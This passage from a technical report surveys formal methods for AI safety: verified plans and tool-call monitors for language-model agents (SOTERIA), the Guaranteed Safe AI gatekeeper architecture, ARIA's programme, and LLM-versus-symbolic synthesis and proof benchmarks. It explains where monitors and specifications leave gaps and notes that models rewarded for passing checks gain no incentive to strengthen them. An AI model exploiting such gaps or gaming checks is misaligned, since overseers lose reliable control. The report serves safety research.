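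The robot also completed 20 of 21 runs with unexpected or successive faults, while conventional procedures written in advance completed none. That comparison is less informative, because those procedures are designed to stop and wait for instructions when a fault occurs that they don't cover.

Safety in this design depends on the sensors and on the designers' list of irreversible operations. The lunar model has only two: removing a module from a live unit and handing over cargo. If the designers had wrongly classed another action as reversible, the robot could have taken it on a false assumption, and the theorem would not have covered the mistake.

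### Language models with a library of sub-plans

Some actions in office software are irreversible, such as cancelling a booking. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model must write its plans in a small typed language before it uses any tools. A plan is a graph of states. Each transition makes at most one tool call, and conditions on the results determine the next state. For standard procedures, such as cancellations and refunds, the planner can call verified sub-plans that have their own contracts.

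An automatic verifier called Dafny then checks that every tool call meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the company's policy. In an airline example, the plan looks up a reservation, calculates its age, and cancels it if it is no more than 24 hours old. But the policy also requires the agent to confirm first that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. Formally, every cancellation must come after a check of the same reservation that returned "true". No path in the plan contains this check, so Dafny rejects the plan and the model tries again, up to eight times.

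A language model then carries out the plan. Since it may depart from the plan, a monitor checks each tool call against the same rules and blocks any call that would break one.

He and colleagues tested four models from 2025 and 2026 on 207 tasks. With SOTERIA, none of them broke a rule. The table gives the number of tasks completed by the strongest of the four, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | Total | Completed without SOTERIA | Of these, without a violation | Completed with SOTERIA |
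|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 32 | 26 | 44 |
| Retail | 114 | 61 | 53 | 103 |
| Files, documents and terminal | 43 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

On the airline and retail tasks, the restrictions made the model more useful as well as safer. On the third group, the model completed five fewer tasks with the restrictions than without them. However, it had broken a rule in eight of the 13 tasks it completed without restrictions, so whether this is a loss depends on how much those rules matter. One rule required the agent to read each file back after writing it, and a user might gladly give up that check to get the task finished.

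The monitor enforced the same rules that defined a violation, so the zero violations show that the monitor works but can't show that the rules capture the whole policy. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

Another test separated the effects of the plan and the monitor. Without verification or the monitor, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations on the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash committed 27. Verifying the plans reduced these numbers only to 10 and 24. Adding sub-plans gave 12 and 22, and adding the monitor brought both to zero. Most of the reduction therefore came from the monitor, which checks actions one at a time, much as a shield does, rather than from the correctness of the plan.

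The verified plan still has two advantages. It gives the model another way forward after a blocked action, and it can include steps the model must take later. A monitor can stop a model from writing a file without permission, but it can't make the model read the file back afterwards. A verifier can reject a plan that omits this step.

Sub-plans also made the proofs easier. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed the verifier within the allowed attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The verifier uses only a sub-plan's contract, not its internal steps, which makes it fast but allows the battery problem to return. Suppose a customer may receive only one refund a day, and a plan calls two sub-plans that each issue one. If their contracts don't mention refunds, the verifier can't detect the conflict. The monitor records every call, so it can detect it, but only if somebody has written a rule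 for the refund limit.

Formalizing the policy took a few hours for each group of tasks and produced between 24 and 41 rules. The plan language doesn't allow general loops, so a plan can't keep checking until a seat becomes free. A strict mode also blocks any action outside the plan, even a harmless one. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, a plan written only for the cancellation won't permit the lookup.

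*SPA* (2026) restricts plans further to control where private information goes. Its language has a small set of step types for tasks such as reading, branching and reporting. It allows no arbitrary computation in conditions and no expressions in tool arguments, so a checker can decide whether a plan is safe without running it. As with GR(1), making the language less expressive makes the check easier.

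Rules can also apply directly to a robot's movements. *STeP* (2026) uses signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities such as distances change over time. In tests that added requirements to a robot arm's tasks, it completed 80% of runs without breaking a requirement, compared with 14% and 20% for two other methods. It broke a requirement in the other 20% of runs, compared with 53% and 55% for the others. The robot therefore finished its task in every run that met the requirements, but formal rules alone didn't guarantee that a run would meet them.

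A language model can also describe the planning problem and leave the planning to a symbolic tool. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models' descriptions in PDDL, the standard language for such tools, were nearly always well formed, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. The lower figure is for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current models probably do better. These errors are dangerous because a planner can produce a valid plan for the wrong problem.

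### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general architecture for AI systems that need strong safety guarantees. It has three parts:

- a world model, here of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification in the world model, or which puts a limit on the probability of failure.

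Dalrymple and colleagues rank several ways to build each part. World models range from black-box simulators learned from data to models that experts have audited, or even models derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. They consider a verifier strong enough only if it can give a bound on failure after a finite amount of work.

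The architecture doesn't specify how the AI system produces its plans, and the paper is "agnostic" about how the system was built. A neural network that nobody understands may propose a plan, which the verifier then accepts or rejects. In this report's terms, this is post hoc verification of each plan. A library of verified steps could make plans easier to verify, but the proposal doesn't require one.

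The paper includes a route closer to synthesis, taken from 2023 work by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Developers would replace neural networks, or important modules of them, with ordinary software that a tool can verify. An AI system could write this software directly, or researchers could extract a trained network's algorithm as code using automated interpretability tools, which analyse what the network has learned. Tegmark and Omohundro also want to start from hardware with proofs and combine small compliant components into larger ones. One of the suggested products is a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens.

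Replacement works best for modules with a clear specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to formally define correctness for a self-driving car's object detector. They suggest specifying safety for the whole car instead, for example that it doesn't collide with anything. This avoids defining what a pedestrian looks like, but the proof then depends on some other assumption about what the detector will miss.

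David Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to demonstrate this architecture on real problems and build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

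The programme now has narrower goals. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. She has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, gives a total budget of £59 million and lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first round will run to its end and the revised plan keeps physical systems as a later goal. The programme ends in late 2027.

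Because of these changes, the programme's main tests will involve software, where the world model is easiest to get right. The reasons ARIA gives for the changes concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, so they aren't evidence that the architecture fails.

### Does a guarantee about a model reach the world?

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that proofs about a model establish much about the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson's argument, from his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that the proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He adds that a useful prediction also needs detailed data about the starting conditions. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees that its software would run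 as designed, but no proof that it would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

The reply accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that a model can be imprecise and still be correct. For example, a model might give only an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature, without predicting its value. If the model allows everything that can happen, even if it also allows some things that can't, a proof about the model also holds in the world. Such a model doesn't need exact starting conditions either. In case the model is wrong, the reply proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative controller when they don't match.

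The logic of this reply is sound. In the track example, a model with 0.2 metres of slip remains correct on a floor where the wheels slip by only 0.1. But a model that allows enough slip to be safe on every floor may leave the robot with no strategy. The dispute therefore depends on whether there are models wide enough to include what really happens and narrow enough to permit useful plans. Such a model is likely to exist for a robot on a known track, but this is much less certain for a system that deals with people or markets. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the model include a set of possible human behaviours, though the larger that set is, the fewer plans will pass.

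The monitor helps most when errors develop slowly, because it can detect a wrong prediction only after the world has departed from the model. By then, an irreversible action may already be complete. The fallback controller's proof may also rely on the same mistaken assumption. For example, if the floor is too slippery for the main plan to work, the plan for stopping may fail too.

Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. A calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues supports this concern. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that a plan is safe for n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that it is safe in the world. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000 steps. The reply suggests verifying a short period at a time and moving the system to a safe mode if the next verification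 fails. That works for a robot that can stop safely, but some systems cannot, such as an aircraft in flight, which still has to land.

Both defences of the programme also include the point that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, but it doesn't answer Dickson's narrower complaint that words such as "guarantee" may lead people to expect more certainty than the model can support.

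### Can a library keep pace with its planner?

A more capable planner can often make better use of the same library without any new proofs, since it may find longer combinations of steps or choose better among them. Expanding the library can also take little work. Adding a 21st step requires one more proof and 41 new pairs to compare, but it allows more than 6 trillion additional ten-step plans, although most of them would be useless.

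The difficulty comes from plans that need a new kind of step. If the hospital robot's planner finds that a drone would be faster, nobody can approve the plan until the library has a proved step for the drone. The drone may also introduce shared limits, such as airspace and weather, that the old contracts don't cover. Until engineers add the step and these limits, the planner has to use a worse plan or produce none. As the break-even calculation for templates showed, a library loses its value when too many tasks fall outside it, and people tend to give more capable planners harder and more unusual tasks.

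The SOTERIA results are mixed on whether restrictions hurt stronger planners more. On the file and document tasks, the two Claude models completed fewer tasks with the restrictions than without them, while the GPT and Gemini models completed at least as many. This would fit the idea, but the differences were five tasks or fewer. On the airline and retail tasks, the strongest model gained at least as much as most of the others. Those tasks follow standard procedures that the library of sub-plans covers well, so how well the library suits the tasks may matter more than the planner's ability.

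AI may also help extend libraries. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code (other counts give about 20). At that rate, no library could keep up with a rapidly improving planner. But the letter also describes a team that used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the language Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. If a planner can write a new step together with its proof, and a small trusted program can check that proof, the library can grow as fast as the planner works.

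The contracts are harder to automate than the proofs. A checker can confirm that a new step meets its contract, assuming that the tools it uses meet theirs. It can't confirm that the airline's cancellation tool cancels only one reservation, or that a drone uses at most 60% of its battery in a strong wind. Engineers have to establish these facts by testing or measurement, so each new tool adds work that a faster prover doesn't remove. A shield avoids part of this work because it doesn't need a contract for every plan, but its world model still has to include every action that could cause harm. A more capable planner is more likely to find an action the model leaves out.

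## AI models that propose designs for a checker to test

A planner with a library of verified parts can only combine steps that engineers have already proved correct. A language model can also design a whole controller or program without a library. It writes a candidate from the specification, and a model checker either accepts the candidate or returns a counterexample, which the language model uses to repair the design. This repeats until a design passes or somebody stops the process.

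A model's candidate design isn't correct by construction, because nothing prevents the model from writing a wrong one. The loop still releases only designs that meet the specification, as the counterexample loop for sketches does, but that guarantee comes entirely from the check. A sketching tool proposes fillings with an exact algorithm, which never repeats one that has failed and can report that the sketch has no solution. A language model, however, may repeat an old mistake or make a new one while fixing the last. If it never finds a design that meets the specification, the designer still doesn't know whether one exists.

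Suppose a model has to design the arbiter for two clients:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Grant client 1 whenever it asks, and client 2 when it asks alone | Both clients ask at every step, and client 2 never gets the bus |
| If both ask, grant the one that didn't get the last grant (client 1 at the start); otherwise grant whoever asks | Both ask once and then stay silent, and client 2 never gets the bus |
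| Remember open requests and serve the client that has waited longest | none |

The second proposal fixes the first mistake but works only if clients keep requesting the bus until they get it. It fails because the response rules also cover a request that lasts a single step. The third proposal, the queue arbiter, passes.

### Language models and symbolic tools on four kinds of problem

In March 2026, Egolf and colleagues compared symbolic tools with two language models, GPT-5 and the much smaller open model Qwen-2.5-Coder. GPT-5 had one attempt per problem, with medium reasoning and at most 16,384 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word). Qwen could retry the same prompt until time ran out. Neither model saw any counterexamples, because the study aimed to measure what language models can do on their own. The time limit was 10 minutes per problem, or 15 for recursive functions.

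| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers from LTL | 433 | ltlsynt: 396 | 229 | 50 |
| Expressions in a grammar | 148 | cvc5: 137 | 143 | 96 |
| Distributed protocols with gaps | 171 | PolySemist: 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | Cataclyst: 41 | 41 | 39 |

Egolf and colleagues took their LTL problems from the 2025 synthesis competition, using those they found marked as realizable. GPT-5 did much worse than ltlsynt on these but about as well as the symbolic tools on the other problems. The methods also solved different problems, and 147 of the 148 grammar problems were solved by at least one of them. Egolf and colleagues therefore suggest running symbolic tools and language models in parallel.

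The symbolic tools were faster than GPT-5 on all four tasks. On the LTL problems they solved, ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds on average and GPT-5 took 107 seconds, even though GPT-5 ran on much more powerful hardware. The 433 queries cost about $40 in total.

Qwen often repeated itself. Fewer than half of its 16,824 answers to the protocol problems were distinct, and its 516 answers for one recursive function included only two different ones. A symbolic tool that lists candidates in order can avoid such repeats. But when Qwen solved a recursive function, it needed only 1.3 attempts on average, while Cataclyst went through hundreds of candidates. Many of these functions work on lists and trees, so Qwen had probably seen similar code in training.

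GPT-5's results also depended on the output language. It solved 150 of the LTL problems when it had to write circuits in AIGER, the competition's format, which numbers every signal and gate, and 229 when it could write in SMV, the model checker's own input language. Much of the difference came from syntax errors, which fell from 145 to 51 with SMV.

SMV allows designs that can get stuck, which a synthesis algorithm would never produce. LTL rules are about infinite runs, so a machine that gets stuck has no infinite run and can't break any rule. Egolf and colleagues therefore had the model checker reject machines that can get stuck. They also checked that each accepted machine always responds to the same inputs in the same way. An LTL synthesis tool builds machines with both properties automatically, but when a language model writes the design, someone has to add these checks.

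### Designs that the checker could not confirm

Egolf and colleagues also ran the model checker on ltlsynt's 396 designs. It confirmed 354 and found no errors, but couldn't finish checking the other 42 within ten minutes. ltlsynt had built each design in about five minutes or less.

This can happen because a game solver works out which positions are winning, and that information is most of a correctness proof. The finished circuit doesn't include it, so the model checker has to construct its own proof. The result is consistent with LTL synthesis being harder than model checking in the worst case, because these are problems that ltlsynt solved, and its circuits may be large and hard to check.

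The correctness theorem for ltlsynt's algorithm also covers the 42 unconfirmed designs, so the remaining doubt is about bugs in the program. The 354 successful checks are good evidence against frequent bugs. If ltlsynt got one design in a hundred wrong, 354 correct designs in a row would occur only about 3% of the time. This evidence is weaker for the 42 because they are probably more complicated, and a rare bug may be more likely to affect them.

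GPT-5 produced 41 SMV designs that the checker could neither confirm nor refute, even when Egolf and colleagues gave it another ten minutes. They rightly counted these as failures, since there was no other evidence that the designs were correct. Of the GPT-5 SMV designs that the checker did settle, 229 met the specification and 40 (about 15%) violated it. An engineer could reasonably use an unconfirmed design from ltlsynt but not one from GPT-5, because correct-by-construction methods like ltlsynt's provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on whether a checker can finish.

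None of GPT-5's AIGER designs timed out in the checker. GPT-5 produced more correct designs in the more expressive language, but also more designs that were too hard to check.

### Feedback and longer reasoning

*Natural Synthesis*, from May 2026, reports much better results for language models. It tests Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on all 1,586 LTL problems from the 2025 competition. The models write their designs in Verilog, a language for designing chips. Schmitt and colleagues removed comments and names from the specifications so that the models couldn't infer the answer from them.

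The model must also decide whether the specification is realizable. If the model decides that no system can meet the specification, it writes a machine for the environment, and the checker tests whether this machine forces every possible system to violate the specification. The checker can therefore test both answers, whereas the competition doesn't require a checkable machine for "unrealizable".

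To make checking easier, Schmitt and colleagues split each specification. For an arbiter with one assumption and three guarantees, they check separately that the assumption implies each guarantee. These checks are smaller, and a failed one shows the model which guarantee its design broke. The checker gets 10 minutes and 32 GB of memory.

| Model | Solved without feedback | After one round | After two rounds |
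|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

ltlsynt, the competition's winner, solved 1,297. GPT-5.5 was ahead of it before receiving any feedback, and after two rounds it led by 170 problems. The first round of feedback solved about 30% of the remaining problems for each model, and the second solved 13% for GPT-5.5 and 16% for Gemini. Some of the others probably can't benefit, because a checker that runs out of time has no counterexample to return.

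Reasoning made a much larger difference than feedback. These are GPT-5.5's results without feedback at each reasoning setting:

| Reasoning setting | Average reasoning tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 123 |
| Low | 1,025 | 911 |
| Medium | 3,450 | 1,287 |
| High | 5,343 | 1,378 |
| Highest | 6,892 | 1,392 |

The competition's problems are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But if GPT-5.5 had mostly memorized solutions, it should have solved more than 123 problems without reasoning. The gains from reasoning also shrink at higher settings. Going from medium to the highest setting doubles the reasoning but adds only 105 solved problems.

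The completion detector for 27 clients suggests why language models can beat symbolic tools. The detector has to signal when all its clients have finished. Any correct detector must remember which clients have finished since the last signal, so it needs about 134 million states. In Verilog, the same detector is a 27-bit register and a few lines of logic. A model, like a human designer, can write those lines without considering each state.

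The effect is clearest on the largest versions of such adjustable problems. Of 57 such versions, GPT-5.5 solved 41 on average and Gemini 38, while ltlsynt and SemML solved 19 each.

### Why the two studies disagree

A table in *Natural Synthesis* makes the disagreement look larger than it is. It lists GPT-5 as solving 229 of 1,586 problems, or 14%, in the tests by Egolf and colleagues. But they tried only 433 problems, so the rate should be 53%. ltlsynt solved 91% of the same 433 problems.

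Schmitt and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to their use of counterexamples, Verilog, more reasoning and unrealizable specifications. Counterexamples can't be the main reason, since GPT-5.5 outperformed ltlsynt without them. The output language could matter more, because GPT-5 solved 79 more problems when it wrote SMV instead of AIGER, but neither study tests the same model in both SMV and Verilog.

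Some of GPT-5's failures came from its token limit, which it reached on 72 of the problems in SMV. But GPT-5.5 didn't do better simply by reasoning for longer, since GPT-5 wrote 8,930 tokens per problem on average, more than GPT-5.5 used for reasoning at its highest setting.

Unrealizable specifications account for 752 of the 1,392 problems that GPT-5.5 solved without feedback. Schmitt and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for ltlsynt, so their results don't show whether GPT-5.5 or ltlsynt does better on realizable specifications, the only kind that Egolf and colleagues tested.

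Their explanation leaves out the most obvious difference, that GPT-5.5 is a newer model than GPT-5. Nobody has run both under the same conditions, but the newer model and the better output language probably explain most of the gap. If so, the March result for LTL is weak evidence of what current models can do. ltlsynt's unconfirmed designs keep their advantage however good the models become at guessing.

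### One design for any number of clients

Schmitt and colleagues also asked the models for designs that work for any number of clients, n. For the completion detector, the model had to write one Verilog module with n as a parameter. Since no algorithm can always check such a design for every n, the checker tests it at individual values of n, up to the largest in the competition's library.

On 57 such problems, averaged over three runs, GPT-5.5 solved 35.7 with or without feedback. Gemini solved 35.0 without feedback and 38.3 with it. These numbers are only slightly lower than those for a single large size, so a general design doesn't seem to be much harder for the models to write.

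However, "solved" means less here, because a design can pass every test and still be wrong for larger systems. For example, a design that numbers its clients with five bits works for up to 32 clients and fails for 33, so the checker won't find the error if the largest test has 27 clients. The ring of bus arbiters that Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov synthesized has a stronger guarantee, because a theorem extends the result from a small ring to every larger one. A language model's design would have the same kind of guarantee only if it came with a proof for every number of clients.

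### Starting from plain English

In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues wrote English descriptions of the same 57 problems, at the largest sizes in the library. Gemini first translated each description into a temporal-logic specification and then wrote a design. A separate tool compared the translation with the true specification, with a limit of 30 minutes. The results are averages over three runs:

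| Machine-written specification | Out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the true one | 9.3 |
| Proved different | 8.7 |
| Undecided within the limit | 26.3 |
| Still had syntax errors after three attempts | 12.7 |

Of the translations the tool could decide, about half differed in meaning from the original. A different translation may still be usable, because English descriptions can be ambiguous and a translation stricter than the original still leads to acceptable designs.

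On average, 33.7 designs met the machine-written specification, but only 25.7 of these also passed the check against the true one. The other eight, about a quarter, either broke the true specification or were too hard to check in time. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that changes of meaning are not the dominant problem. But a user who starts from English has no true specification to compare with, and would have accepted all 33.7 designs.

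When Gemini wrote Verilog directly from the English, 31.7 designs met the true specification, compared with 30.0 when it wrote a formal specification first. The formal specification therefore didn't help the model design the circuit. It is still useful because an engineer can read and correct it, and because a model checker can't check a design against English.

The descriptions in this experiment are unusually precise. The one for the completion detector follows its formula almost clause by clause. Most requirements documents are vaguer, so models would probably make more mistakes with them.

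### Programs that come with proofs

A model checker has to find its own argument that a design is correct. A language model can make this easier by writing part of the argument, such as a loop invariant. Languages for this work include Dafny, Lean and Verus (for Rust programs). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses for language models. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he writes, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the language model has to try again.

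Models are now very good at filling in missing proof steps. The DafnyBench benchmark consists of 782 Dafny programs without their invariants and other hints, which the model must restore. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single model in one evaluation solved about 89% of the programs, and about 96% were solved by at least one model. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) solved 725 (92.7%) with a system that repairs its proofs using the verifier's feedback. They also introduced a harder benchmark of 250 competition problems, in which the model receives a formal specification and must write both the program and the proof.

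Producing complete verified programs in Rust is much harder. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 687 problems from the VeriContest benchmark. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 5.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1.9%. The paper's own system, which uses Claude Opus 4.7 to write and repair Dafny programs and then translates them into Rust, succeeded in 7.8% of attempts. The conditions differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems. But all of them are far below the scores on DafnyBench, which suggests that restoring a missing proof is a small part of producing a verified program.

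High scores can also be uninformative if the verifier has little to prove. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for generating Dafny programs and found that the verifier accepted 99.1% of them on HumanEval, a set of simple coding tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had proved only basic facts, such as that the programs terminate, and nothing general about their results. The method's example prompt caused this by asking for tests that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs.

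Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues caution that the other programs' postconditions aren't all empty, because a postcondition can also state the requirement directly. Their own system rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two Rust benchmarks.

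*log who watches the watchers* by kirancodes describes how ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib, and proved it correct without human help. In *lf-lean*, the company Theorem used AI to translate from Rocq to Lean. People define once what counts as a correct translation, and that definition applies to every item. Theorem reports that this was 350 times as fast as manual verification. Like a proved generator, this method uses a fixed amount of human work for many outputs, but each output still needs its own proof.

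### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Language models can also prove properties of software that people wrote long ago. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a joint project with Theorem.

The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to look for crashes. The libraries already had such tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, so Claude had to prove that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The work took a few weeks.

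The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). One program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but the small core program of the proof assistant Rocq checks every step, so no one has to. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

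This is strong evidence that verifying systems after they are built is becoming much easier, which weakens the case for building templates. The project also avoided most of the work of writing specifications, because it could take the properties to prove from existing tests, and "does not crash" means the same thing for every library.

The guarantee is therefore narrow. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, unless a test has an assertion that would catch them. The proofs cover 239 entry points rather than everything the libraries can do, and they assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what two security firms believe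 is the first published proof of this kind for a complete x86 program under Linux.

### When checking takes longer than searching

A simple formula shows what happens when searching gets cheap. Suppose the model takes g minutes to write a design, the checker takes c minutes, and each design passes with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the loop takes on average

(g + c) / p

minutes. With g = 4, c = 10 and p = 0.5, that is 28 minutes. A better model with g = 1 and p = 0.9 needs about 12. Even a perfect model that answers instantly needs 10, because every design still has to pass the check. A better model can't push the total below c, and if it writes more complicated designs, c may rise.

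Checking already limited GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Schmitt and colleagues report that a significant fraction of the models' unsolved problems failed because the checker ran out of time. The models may have solved some of these, but nobody can tell without a finished check.

One way to reduce c is to ask the model for designs that are easy to check. If the checker times out, the loop can reject the design and request a simpler one. The restrictions that originally made synthesis practical, such as a restricted language or a library of verified parts, could also help here. They make less difference to a model that can guess well, but they still limit how complicated the check can become. As before, they also limit what the designer can express, and they may make the design slower or the circuit larger.

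The model can also write a proof with its design, so that the checker only has to confirm each step. Most of the work of checking then becomes a search for the proof, which a language model can do by trial and error. Symbolic tools could also supply proofs. Bounded synthesis already returns numbers that serve as a proof that its machine is correct, and a game solver could export its winning region with the circuit. A checker might then confirm some of the 42 designs on which it ran out of time.

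Making proofs easier to produce doesn't correct errors in the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that it moves the bottleneck to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the evidence from AI-written programs also supports their argument. Rewarding an AI model for passing the check doesn't encourage it to add a rule that would make passing harder, and a checker can't detect that the rule is missing.

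## Writing and validating the specification

When a rule is missing from a specification, a synthesized controller may do real damage. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, specified a small robot that carries cargo between stations. It had to avoid obstacles, lift and drop cargo only at stations, keep delivering, never drop cargo where it had picked it up, and stop when somebody pressed the emergency button. In their paper on the specification language Spectra, Maoz and Ringert recall that one synthesized controller lifted cargo when the forklift was already carrying some, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. None of the rules forbade this. They added a monitor that tracks whether the forklift is loaded, and a new guarantee:

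□((loaded → ¬lift) ∧ (¬loaded → ¬drop))

### Five ways to get a specification wrong

| Fault | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | The forklift's rules without the one above | The forklift may lift cargo twice |
| Guarantee met vacuously | □(load → ◇deliver) | A robot that never loads anything obeys the rule |
| Contradictory rules | locked ∧ □(locked → ○locked) ∧ □◇¬locked | No run obeys all three rules |
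| Unrealizable demand | □(car → ◇green) ∧ □(fog → ¬green) | A car arrives and the fog never clears |
| Assumption that the system can break | Assume □(home → ¬fault) | The robot drives home with a fault, and its guarantees no longer apply |

Contradictions and unrealizable demands show up as soon as the designer runs the tool, because no controller can meet the specification. With the other three faults, the tool still returns a controller and reports success.

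A guarantee can become nearly empty when a designer weakens it for a good reason. Obstacles could block the forklift again and again, so Maoz and Ringert reduced "always keep on delivering cargo" to

□◇(drop ∨ emergency ∨ obstacle)

A forklift that parks in front of an obstacle and goes on sensing it obeys this rule without delivering anything.

The assumption in the last row of the table comes from a student project. A patrolling robot sometimes develops an engine fault, which ends when the robot returns to its starting point, so the students assumed that there is no fault whenever the robot is home. Suppose also that a fault always lasts until the robot gets home. At each step, the environment sets the fault signal before the robot moves, so it can't switch the signal off in time for the robot's arrival. When the robot moves home with the fault still on, the assumption fails and the environment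 has no legal next move. Bloem and colleagues define such a play as a win for the system.

GR(1) already makes a player lose for breaking its own step-by-step rules, but that doesn't help here because the robot has broken none. The students had to give the environment one more step:

□(home → ○¬fault)

Researchers call a specification non-well-separated if the system can force the environment to violate the assumptions, as it could before this repair.

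### Why synthesis finds the gaps

A programmer who writes a forklift controller by hand knows that the forklift shouldn't lift twice, even if nobody wrote that in the requirements. A synthesis algorithm has only the formulas, so it may return a strategy that no engineer would consider.

The standard GR(1) algorithm can even steer the system towards a broken assumption. In each pass, its solver adds positions from which the system can force the next step into a given set, whatever legal input the environment chooses. This condition is trivially true where the environment has no legal input, so the solver adds these dead ends in its first pass, along with positions where the system can fulfil the current guarantee at once. A position one move from a dead end can be added in the second pass, even if the goal is ten moves away. Since the controller makes progress by moving to positions from earlier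 passes, it drives the robot into the dead end.

A language model that writes the design may avoid some of these oddities because it has learned from human-written designs, but a checker would still accept an odd design.

### Debugging with Spectra

Ma’ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 computer science students through a semester of using Spectra. The students worked in pairs to specify a robot that drives between two points, a patrolling robot, a vacuum cleaner and the traffic lights at a junction, then ran the synthesized controllers in simulations. The researchers taught them what the language means but not how synthesis works, because they wanted to see how ordinary software engineers would manage. They analysed 599 versions of 88 specifications and 2,809 chat messages.

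About 12% of the saved versions were unrealizable. The real share was probably higher, since students likely repaired many specifications before saving them. All ten teams mentioned unrealizability frequently, and it took up about a tenth of their discussions.

One remedy is to find an unrealizable core, a set of guarantees that no system can meet together but that becomes realizable without any one of them. A tool can find a core by removing each guarantee in turn and restoring it only if the remaining ones are realizable. For the lock in the table, the core is all three rules. Any two of them are compatible, so a designer who compared them only in pairs would not find the conflict.

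This method needs about one realizability check per guarantee, and the median junction specification had 30 guarantees. In earlier research, cores tended to contain about 18% of the guarantees, which would be five or six for the junction. One team got a core of 14 statements spread over the whole specification, and each check took at least half an hour. The team went back to disabling paragraphs by hand and restoring them in different orders.

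Another team used cores successfully. Its junction had to let every car through eventually, but not in fog or during roadworks. The first core showed that permanent fog made this impossible, so the students assumed □◇¬fog. The second showed the same for roadworks, so they assumed □◇¬works. The specification was still unrealizable, because fog and roadworks could take turns. What the junction needs is a moment when both are absent:

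□◇(¬fog ∧ ¬works)

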